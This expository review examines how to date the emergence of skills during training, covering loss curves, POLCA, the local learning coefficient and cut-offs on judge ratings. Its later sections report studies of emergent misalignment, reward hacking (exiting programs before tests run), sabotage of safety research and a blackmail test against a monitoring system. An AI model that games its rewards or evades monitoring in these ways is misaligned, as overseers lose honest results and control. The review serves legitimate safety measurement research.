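Here merging recovers 7 points without further training, so the model already had the skill behind them, but it was masked. Decaying the learning rate without maths text adds 1 more point, which could come from removing noise that merging missed or from general learning at the low rate. The last 4 points need maths text, so they are the most likely to reflect something the model learned during the decay. To test whether that learning needed a low rate, researchers would also have to continue the constant-rate run on both mixtures and merge the checkpoints.

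None of the studies described here ran the branch without the relevant text. At 100 billion tokens each, the two decay branches would add only 2% to the tokens processed in a 10-trillion-token run. Choosing what to remove would be harder, because a model can learn arithmetic from recipes, sports results and price lists as well as from textbooks. If the filter missed such text, some newly taught skill would look as if the model had it before the learning rate fell.

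## How can measurement hide real stages?

A model can learn in sudden stages while its average scores change smoothly. This happens when the stages come at different times for different test questions or in different training runs. A score can also miss a stage if it measures only whether answers are right, not how the model reaches them, or if the prompt fails to bring out a skill. Noise at a high learning rate and wide gaps between checkpoints, both covered earlier, can hide stages too.

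### One hundred sudden steps

Suppose a model learns 100 skills, one every 1,000 training steps. Each skill affects a different 1% of the test tokens, and when the model learns it, the loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 1 within ten steps. Each drop lowers the average loss by 0.01, so the average falls from 2 to 1 over the run. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the plot of average loss is a straight line. A second model whose 100 skills all improve steadily from the first step to the last would give the same line.

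The skills need not arrive at a steady pace. If the first arrives at step 100 and each later one arrives at a step number about 7% higher than the one before, the last arrives near step 100,000 and half have arrived by about step 3,000. The average loss then falls quickly at first and more slowly later, like a typical loss curve, although no single skill improves that way.

If the model learned ten of the skills at the same time, the average would drop by 0.1 and the drop would be visible in the plot. Induction heads produce a small bump like this, but Barez and colleagues say that most transitions are too small to detect even in the slope of the loss curve. A slope without bumps is therefore not evidence that no transitions occurred.

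If each token depends on one skill, tracking the loss on each token separates skills that the average loss mixes together, but many tokens depend on several. To predict the tens digit of 347 + 285, a model has to add the right pair of digits and carry a 1 from the units. If it learns the two skills at different times, the token's loss falls twice, and grouping tokens by their loss curves won't cleanly isolate either skill.

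### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split each token's loss further with a method called POLCA. It uses directions in weight space, each a fixed combination of changes to all the weights.

1. At regular intervals in training, they find the direction in which the loss on a sample of training text curves most steeply, leaving out the directions they already have.
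2. For each token, they take the slope of its loss along a direction and multiply it by the distance the weights moved that way before the next checkpoint. With a small correction for curvature, this gives the part of the token's loss change that belongs to that direction.
3. They add these parts up over training, which gives one curve for each token in each direction.
4. Within each direction, they discard the tokens whose curves rise overall and use a clustering algorithm to group the rest by the shape of their curves. The algorithm leaves out tokens that fit no group.

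Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and the weights move 0.03 along the first and 0.05 along the second. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.06 and the second raises it by 0.05, so the net drop of 0.01 hides two much larger changes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums, using 50 directions. When they grouped the digits by ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digit's position in the answer, but at most 51% of the digits in any group needed a carry. A random group would have about as many, since carries reach the tens digit in 45% of random sums and the hundreds digit in just under 50%. When they used POLCA, 97% of the digits in the purest group needed a carry.

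They then trained a 40-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Ordinary loss curves showed sudden changes only very early in training. One group found with POLCA consisted of cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the loss moved the opposite way on similar-looking phrases that were not renamings, such as items in a list.

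### Jumps found by searching

A search through thousands of small groups will turn up some jumps by chance. Suppose a researcher plots 1,000 groups at 100 checkpoints and counts a jump whenever a group's score rises between neighbouring checkpoints by more than three standard deviations of the noise in that difference. If no group actually improves, each comparison has a 0.135% chance of passing, so the 99,000 comparisons will produce about 134 false jumps. If the researcher then checks each one at the same checkpoint with new test questions, fewer than one should pass again.

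Clustering makes the problem worse because it groups curves by shape. Even if 5,000 curves contain only noise, each has a largest drop somewhere, and averaging those that drop at the same time produces a clear drop. A sudden change in a group's average is therefore weak evidence on its own. The curves in the group also need to share a property that the clustering did not use.

In the arithmetic experiment, the carries meet this test, because the algorithm was given only the curves and not which digits needed a carry. But Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task, and the 97% is the highest figure from any group in any direction. The figure would probably be lower on a different task.

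They also tried other directions in place of the steepest ones. The last column of the table gives the share of groups whose sudden change came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

| Directions | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a late change |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest at each point in training | 97% | 36% |
| Same method, checkpoints in random order | 86% | 30% |
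| Random | 90% | 3% |

Even random directions separated the carries fairly well, so that result depends little on how the researchers chose the directions. The evidence for the late changes is much weaker, since they almost vanish with random directions. Real transitions might occur mainly in steep directions, but Kangaslahti and colleagues say that the steepest ones are also likely to reflect oscillating weights. They dropped every direction that raised the average loss over the run, but an oscillating direction can also end with a lower loss and pass this filter. The learning rate was constant after the first 100 steps, so a drop in the learning rate can't explain the late changes.

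The greatest-acceleration rule described earlier, which Kangaslahti and colleagues used to date onsets, adds some doubt because it gives a date for any curve, even one with no transition. Their printed formula also doesn't reverse the sign for a falling loss, so it finds the end of a drop. A drop that began before step 1,000 and ended after it could therefore count as late.

The English results have weaker support. The researchers labelled each group after forming it, by checking whether one or two parts of speech made up 70% of the words at one of four positions, and then refined the labels by hand. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple label of this kind. Tokens that are equally hard to predict often share their grammar, so some groups would probably get a simple label whichever directions the researchers used. Labelling groups from random directions in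 the same way would show how many.

A more direct test would be to undo the movement of the weights along one direction and see whether the model gets worse at carries and at nothing else. Repeating the run with different random seeds would show whether the model learns carries suddenly each time. Even a confirmed jump along one direction would date a change in the weights, but not necessarily a change in the model's answers, as the token whose loss fell by only 0.01 illustrates. POLCA is therefore more useful for finding which questions to examine than for dating when the model first became able to answer them.

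### Averaging over training runs

Averaging over training runs blurs dates in the same way. Suppose ten runs differ only in their random seeds. Eight learn a skill in a sudden jump, each at a different step, and two never learn it. The mean score climbs gradually and stops at 80%, as if the model had only partly mastered the skill. A 90% threshold would give no date, although eight runs learned the skill perfectly.

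In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that real training runs can split into two groups. They compared finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of runs could add the longer numbers and the other could not.

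As the models grew, the mean accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common accuracy jumped. The share of runs above 20% accuracy also rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where successful runs appeared abruptly. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on which group each run fell into.

Exact match could create such groups by itself, because on a 40-token answer the p^k effect turns per-token accuracies of 99% and 95% into scores of 67% and 13%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous score, the highest single-token loss in each answer, averaged over all answers.

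The researchers used the loss on the worst token because a long answer usually fails at only a few places. If 39 tokens have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 5, the average loss is about 0.13, which still looks good, but the worst-token loss is 5. The worst-token loss also changes smoothly with the weights, even when a different token becomes the worst, because a small change in the weights changes each token's loss only slightly. The runs still fell into two groups under this score, and when they were scored by the lowest probability given to any correct token. The split was clear for addition but more blurred for a second task, counting, where the failed runs had a wide spread of losses.

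The mean can also mislead about progress in the counting task. At some widths, the mean over all runs fell as the models got bigger because fewer runs succeeded, even though the average of the successful runs kept improving. Similarly, when a mean over seeds dips partway through training, some runs may be losing the skill while the rest improve.

How much this matters for training curves depends on how much the date of emergence varies between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across runs, though some runs differ substantially. Dating each run separately and reporting the spread works whether the dates are similar or not.

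### Stages in the geometry of the loss

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues look for stages without choosing a skill to test. They track the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss.

In a model with one weight w and loss w², the values of w that keep the loss below a small limit ε form an interval of length 2 × ε^(1/2). The coefficient is the exponent, ½. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2 × ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval 100-fold and the second only tenfold. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. The loss 10w² is sharper than w² but has the same coefficient, so the coefficient does not measure sharpness.

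Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for a language model, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it. They start from a checkpoint and take a few hundred small steps that combine the gradient, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They then multiply the average increase in loss by a constant, which was about 22 for their language model.

That model had two layers and about 3 million weights. The researchers used the coefficient to divide its training into five stages, then looked for changes that matched those stages.

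| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | To use word position and complete common short sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To copy earlier patterns with induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The second model had about 50,000 weights. It received a list of number pairs produced by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. Training again divided into five stages, and in this model the loss curve clearly showed two of the four boundaries.

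Hoogland and colleagues draw the boundaries where the coefficient's smoothed curve is flat. At a peak or trough, the slope crosses zero. The curve may also flatten for a while without turning, so they accept points where the slope reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. They note that the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic.

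The axis matters because the slope on a logarithmic axis is the slope per step multiplied by the step number. Suppose the coefficient rises by 0.010 per step at step 1,000, 0.003 at step 2,000 and 0.002 at step 4,000. The slope keeps falling on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is 10, 6 and 8, and the dip at step 2,000 becomes a boundary if the tolerance is above 6. The coefficient's peaks and troughs stay at the same step on both axes.

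In the language model, the coefficient fell during the third stage and rose in the stages on either side. The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are therefore turning points and don't depend on the tolerance. The boundary at step 900 does depend on it, because the coefficient was rising both before and after that step.

The estimates depend on the settings of the random steps. If the steps are too large, the estimate can explode, and if they are too small, it doesn't settle. If the pull towards the starting point is too weak, the weights can move to a region with a lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. In theory, the coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training has usually not reached. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull was strong enough, but they don't have a theory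 that explains why.

Repeating the training is a good check on all these choices. In five runs of the language model with different seeds, the first four stages appeared every time. The last stage split into two in three runs, but the researchers draw no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. A one-layer model began to use word position at step 900, like the two-layer model, but its coefficient had already turned at step 400, so this was its second boundary. The number of stages is therefore less reliable than the timing of particular changes.

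The matches in the table could be due to chance. The fourth stage doubles the number of steps, and some score will nearly always change in a window that wide. The boundaries recur across seeds without reference to any skill, which partly answers this objection. But the researchers found the matching skills after the fact, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

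### When the method changes but the score doesn't

A smooth continuous score can also hide a change in how a model solves a problem. Suppose that at step 10,000, memorised answers contribute 3.0 to the log-odds of the correct token and a general procedure contributes nothing. By step 11,000, memorised answers contribute 0.2 and the procedure contributes 2.9. The log-odds have risen only from 3.0 to 3.1, even though the model has switched from memorised answers to relying mostly on the general procedure.

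Accuracy can hide a gradual change during grokking. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. During the long period before accuracy on new examples rises, a general method for solving the problems gradually develops inside the network and eventually replaces the memorised answers. Training accuracy shows none of this change, and accuracy on new examples shows only the end of it.

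Zhao and colleagues studied a grammar task in which a model turns statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. For "The cat that doesn't purr does sleep", the correct rule gives "Does the cat that doesn't purr sleep?" A simpler rule moves the first such verb and gives "Doesn't the cat that purr does sleep?" Both rules gave the same question on the training examples, so a model could score nearly 100% on similar examples with either one. If it switched rules during training, that score would not change.

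On sentences where the rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models scored 100%, while some scored 0%. The three-layer models clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. A mean of 70% over several runs could therefore come from runs that all mix the rules, or from seven runs in ten that learned the right rule and three that learned the wrong one.

The small regression model that Hoogland and colleagues trained also changed in ways its main score did not show. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical lists of numbers, so a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data would have shown only steady progress. Over the same period it got worse on lists with unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the signals inside the network, shrank to zero.

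Researchers can find such changes by testing cases where the possible methods give different answers, or by switching off a component and checking whether the answers change. But looking inside the network does not always reveal a sudden event. Barez and colleagues point out that many attention heads can gradually start to act like induction heads, and that their contributions can add up to a sharp change in the model's behaviour.

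### Skills that the prompt doesn't draw out

A model may have a skill that a test fails to detect, for instance because the model does not answer in the required form. The score then rises only when the model learns to take the test, which is later than when it learned the skill.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the answer format can matter. They took a trained model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce valid answers. When the share was 10%, some runs scored near 0% and the others scored 25% or above. When it was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or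 higher.

The models trained on 5% MMLU questions had losses on the correct answers that fell into distinct clusters, although nearly all of the models had an accuracy of about zero. A researcher who saw only the accuracy would conclude that these models were equally far from having the skill.

A model that scores 0% may still know many of the answers. The lower layers started from a trained model that could answer MMLU questions, so some of that knowledge probably survived, but the experiment did not measure how much. One way to measure it would be to score the text of each option, as suggested earlier for the Index model.

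In an invented run, a researcher tests every checkpoint on chemistry questions in three ways.

| Test | First checkpoint above 50% |
|---|---|
| Question alone | Step 60,000 |
| Question after five worked examples | Step 35,000 |
| Question alone, after brief fine-tuning on history questions in the same format | Step 20,000 |

If the model learned the answer format at about step 59,000, its score on the plain questions might jump from 5% to 55%. The jump would be real, but it would mark when the model learned the format. The model would have learned the chemistry at least 39,000 steps earlier, with no visible change in the curve. As with the as-saved and recoverable dates, the later date describes what users would have seen, and the earlier one is better for attribution.

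Fine-tuning on history questions can teach the format but should teach little chemistry. Fine-tuning on chemistry questions could teach the skill itself, which would make the date too early. A useful control is to give the same fine-tuning to a checkpoint from very early in training. If that checkpoint also passes, the fine-tuning is probably teaching the skill.

Results on model size also leave open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models on a target task and found that the ability then emerged in less capable models. Using this shift, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Fine-tuning might have brought out an ability that the smaller models already had. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the result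 as a sign that smaller models have the capacity for the task but saw too few examples of it in their training text. If so, fine-tuning taught the skill, and a date based on fine-tuning would mark when the model was ready to learn the skill quickly.

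## How do these problems affect the dating of misaligned behaviour?

Misaligned behaviour is harder to date than an ordinary skill. It is often rare, another language model usually has to grade it, and it can appear in training runs as short as a few dozen steps. Published records can usually show that a behaviour appeared during a run and roughly when. They are much weaker evidence that it appeared suddenly, or that it came just before or after some other change.

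### Cut-offs on a judge's ratings

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model then expressed goals such as taking over the world, although its training data contained nothing of the kind.

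To measure misaligned behaviour, researchers sample many answers to a fixed set of questions, and a second model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Betley and colleagues reported the share of answers rated below a cut-off. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the criterion from a follow-up by Turner and colleagues (2025), which counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment rating is below 30 and its coherence rating above 50.

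The cut-off can make a gradual drift look like a sudden jump. In the invented run below, the average rating falls by 10 points every 100 steps, and individual ratings are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 15.

| Step | Average rating | Answers rated below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.003% |
| 200 | 70 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 60 | 2.3% |
| 400 | 50 | 9% |
| 500 | 40 | 25% |
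| 600 | 30 | 50% |

The misalignment rate rises by about 2 percentage points in the first 300 steps and 48 in the next 300. It reaches 10% at about step 410, but with a cut-off of 50 it would have reached 10% at about step 210.

Real ratings may not behave like this. If harmless answers score around 90, harmful ones score around 10, and only the proportion of harmful answers changes, the cut-off measures that proportion correctly. Plotting the distribution of ratings at each checkpoint would show which case applies.

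Switching to the average rating doesn't necessarily help, because the judge may already apply a threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges rate the same 100 completions from 0 to 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly 0 or 10 in 39% of its ratings, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 81%, which makes GPT-4.1-mini's average close to a thresholded score. In a separate check, Schreiber and Goldstein found that average ratings and a cut-off gave the same verdict on whether misalignment had emerged in all 23 combinations of model and random seed. That is reassuring about finished models, but two scores that agree at the end of a run can still give different onsets.

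The coherence rule can also produce a jump in the measured misalignment rate. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful throughout a stretch of training, but the judge rates the harmful ones 45 for coherence at one checkpoint and 55 at the next. The measured rate goes from 0% to 10% because the harmful answers became more coherent.

The choice of questions can also determine whether an onset is found at all. Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing results, and about 20% of answers to them were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. If onset were defined as 10% of answers being misaligned, the first set would show an onset and the second would not. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the average rating was lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, by 32 points on "What is your wish?"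 but by only 2 points on a question from someone who was fed up with her husband.

### First sightings of rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its answers, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 100 answers is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A researcher needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

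The date of the first sighting therefore depends on how many answers the researcher samples. Suppose checkpoints are 100 steps apart, and the true rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points from each checkpoint to the next. The table gives the first checkpoint by which the researcher is more likely than not to have seen the behaviour.

| Answers per checkpoint | First sighting |
|---|---|
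| 10 | Step 1,200 |
| 100 | Step 400 |
| 1,000 | Step 100 |

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a harmless model will sometimes receive a low rating. In the GPT-4o experiment, 0.2% of answers from the model trained on secure code fell below the cut-off, compared with 7.5% for the model trained on insecure code. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 answers include at least one apparent case 86% of the time, so dating misalignment by its first apparent case would usually give a date even for a model that isn't misaligned. Comparing each checkpoint with a control avoids this error but takes more answers. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.2% with 80% reliability requires roughly 1,500 answers from each model.

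These figures assume that the answers are independent. Rao and colleagues collected fifty answers to each of eight questions, which gives 400 answers but only eight chances to ask about the right subject.

Measuring probabilities instead of counting cases could reduce the sampling problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. They found that the largest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the set's size, and used this to forecast behaviours at up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. They designed the method to predict risks after release, but a researcher could track these probabilities across checkpoints while the behaviour is still too rare to show up in a count.

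### Internal changes and visible behaviour

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. They fine-tuned models with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Rao and colleagues repeated the approach on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a dataset of risky financial advice.

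One study looked for the transition in the path of the adapter's weights during training. At each step t, it computed the cosine similarity between the change in weights from t back to t − 5 and the change from t forward to t + 5. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. The similarity spiked at about step 200 during the first training on risky advice, but not during later training on safe advice and then on risky advice again. The study found no correlation between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers.

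That comparison is weakened by differences in training. The spike came from the rank-1 adapter, but the behaviour curve came from a larger set of adapters trained at half the learning rate. The weights were also saved every 5 steps, but behaviour was tested only on every 25th checkpoint. If that means every 25th saved copy, the tests were 125 steps apart, which is too far to show whether the behaviour changed at step 200.

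The similarity can also rise when the path doesn't turn. Suppose that in each five-step window the weights move a distance D in a steady direction and a distance N at random. The similarity is then about −D²/(D² + N²), which is −0.9 when D is three times N and −0.1 when N is three times D. As the model finishes learning the data, D shrinks and the similarity rises towards zero. A lasting rise therefore doesn't show that the model changed direction, though a spike that rises and falls again needs another explanation.

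Another apparent transition in this experiment was an artifact of the data. The misaligned model seemed to recover within 40 examples of safe advice, and further training on risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) separates the change in a model's answers into parts. In Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and declined last, at 97% of training, after changes in style and persona had peaked. The two percentages add up to 100, so one may have been calculated from the other, and the 97% should be checked against the original paper before it is used as a date.

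### Dates from a control model

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, in runs of about 40 steps, mostly with two seeds each. They scored checkpoints on 720 sentence completions and looked for the last safe checkpoint, the last one at which the two versions did not differ significantly. Misalignment emerged with both seeds in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

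A significance rule gives a later date when the sample is smaller. Suppose the gap between the two versions is zero until step 8 and then grows by 0.02 standard deviations per step. With 720 completions from each version, a gap of about 0.10 is significant, so the onset is dated to step 13. With 100 from each, the gap must reach 0.28, so the onset is dated to step 22, later by nearly a quarter of the run.

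The models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, by the last safe checkpoint, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. They date task learning by the share of the final gain reached and misalignment by a significance test, so weak early misalignment would count as absent. In one DeepSeek run, however, the misalignment gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply, which is better evidence than the average that misalignment came after the task was learned.

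They also argue that behaviours closer to the training task degrade earlier, and that truthfulness is closer than general alignment to writing insecure code. The dates don't support this well. Five combinations of model and seed got worse on both their alignment test and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The table gives the last safe step for each.

| Model | Seed | Alignment | TruthfulQA |
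|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 32 |

Alignment got worse first in three of the five, and truthfulness in one. The better evidence for the paper's argument is that truthfulness declined in 13 combinations, against 7 for alignment, and followed progress on the task more closely. The width of the intervals is also unclear, because the paper reports saving a checkpoint every 5 steps, but most of the dates are multiples of 4.

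### The learning rate during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs also differ in their learning-rate schedules. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing emergent misalignment, lowers the learning rate linearly to zero in runs of one pass through the data. In longer runs, where misalignment eventually returned despite the prevention method, it uses a constant rate of half the original peak, so that the summed learning rate over the first pass is about the same.

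Onset dates from two runs aren't directly comparable even if the runs have the same total learning rate, summed over steps. Halfway through the pass, a run whose rate decays linearly to zero has used 75% of its total, while a constant-rate run has used 50%. If a behaviour appeared after half the total, its onset would be 29% of the way through the first run and 50% of the way through the second. Dates near the end of a decaying run need particular care because the last tenth of a linear decay contains only 1% of the total. A behaviour that first appears there is more likely to come from falling noise than from new learning.

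In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared learning-rate schedules by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. They used cosine schedules with and without restarts, and cyclic schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss but a better alignment score, and recorded the largest such gap.

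With 24 questions from earlier work, the largest gap between schedules was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On two larger question sets, it shrank to between 1 and 4 points at 200 questions or more. Most of the apparent difference between schedules was therefore noise from the small question set, and picking the largest gap from many pairs exaggerates such noise. How well a run had learned the risky advice predicted misalignment better than its schedule did.

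Dating misalignment by training loss instead of step number should make runs with different schedules easier to compare. The experiment doesn't rule out a jump in misalignment caused by lowering the learning rate, because a lower rate could reduce the loss and raise misalignment at the same time. Branching from a constant-rate run and lowering the rate only in the branch would test this, but none of these studies includes that test.

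OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished GPT-4o model, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried a learning rate of 3% of the default. The alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on their ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its coding-task performance. The learning rate therefore affects how much misalignment is present at the end, but it is unknown whether the lower rate delayed the onset or weakened the behaviour from the start.

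### Reward hacking and misalignment in one run

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers more than others. In reward hacking, the model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to do this on coding tasks also became misaligned in other settings, and even sabotaged safety research.

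*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the effect and tracked hacking and misalignment through training. The study trained Llama-3.3-70B for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Misalignment rose as hacking began, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

These curves support a link between the two behaviours, but they can't establish which came first. They are averages over runs that started hacking at different steps, which blurs the dates. If misalignment followed hacking by two steps in every run, the averages could hide the delay. Lining up the runs by the step at which each began to hack would show the delay if the checkpoints were close enough together.

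The order in which hacking and misalignment appear can also depend on a single test in the misalignment score. In a second set of runs, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Before any reinforcement learning, this model already misbehaved in about 90% of trials of one test, in which it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. A researcher using that test would date misalignment before hacking. With the test excluded, the model's score before reinforcement learning was 0.30, close to the original model's 0.27, and it rose to 0.43 after the model learned to hack.

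The training algorithm in these runs, GRPO, learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem. Once nearly every attempt is a successful hack, those differences vanish and the model stops changing. In the runs that began with synthetic documents, misalignment also stayed flat from then on. A flat stretch at the end of these runs therefore doesn't mean that the model has finished a stage of learning.

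Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning sign that appears before hacking begins. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests and used a complete set to check its work. At each checkpoint, they showed it solutions that passed the incomplete set but failed the complete one. They measured how often it could recognise that each solution was wrong, that the incomplete tests would accept it, and why.

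One study dates sustained hacking to about step 164, when the hack rate had been at least 25% for two evaluations in a row. The warning score crossed 0.35 at step 124, which gives a lead of 40 steps. The lead depends on the threshold chosen for the score. On the study's curves, it is about 20 steps at a threshold of 0.55 and more than 60 at 0.15, which is roughly the score of an honest model. Dating each curve to the point where it is halfway to its plateau gives a lead of about 45 steps. The warning score therefore seems to rise before hacking does, though the size of the lead depends on how it is measured.

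The gap between hacking and broader misalignment is much narrower, at about 5 steps. The warning score rose about 40 steps before hacking and about 45 steps before misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions. Because the dates for hacking and misalignment come from different rules, a 5-step gap is too small to establish which came first.

Beigi and colleagues avoided another artifact by showing the model the same solutions at every checkpoint. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) warns that a test of a model's internal state can become uninterpretable if the behaviour under study determines which items are tested. If researchers tested only the problems that a model had not yet hacked, the set would change as hacking spread, and the average score could change even if the model's understanding of each problem did not.

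The visible behaviour can disappear while the ability remains. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched some copies of the model to rewards based on the complete tests. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the warning score barely moved. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. Judging from behaviour alone, it would look as if hacking had emerged a second time, much faster than the first.

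Researchers also disagree about what counts as a reward-hacking model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) applies the label when hacked answers outnumber correct ones, or when correctness falls below half its original rate. By that rule, a model that hacks 15% of problems and solves 12% is a reward hacker, while one that hacks 30% and solves 40% is not. Beigi and colleagues' 25% rule would classify both models the opposite way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* also notes that hacking can begin at different points in different runs. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the onset shifts with the learning rate, the model's size, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the prompts.

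### Scores from the start and end

Many studies score only the original model and the finished one. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does this to decide whether misalignment has emerged, requiring a significant increase that also exceeds the drift caused by harmless fine-tuning. This suits its aim of predicting which datasets cause misalignment, but scores from two checkpoints only place the onset somewhere between them, and here that interval is the whole run.

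Even that interval can be wrong if the behaviour was present at the start but too rare to detect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained it, and that it resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. A researcher who started testing during reinforcement learning would attribute the behaviour to the wrong training data. Testing between the two stages might also miss it. If the model hacked on 0.5% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of showing no hacking.
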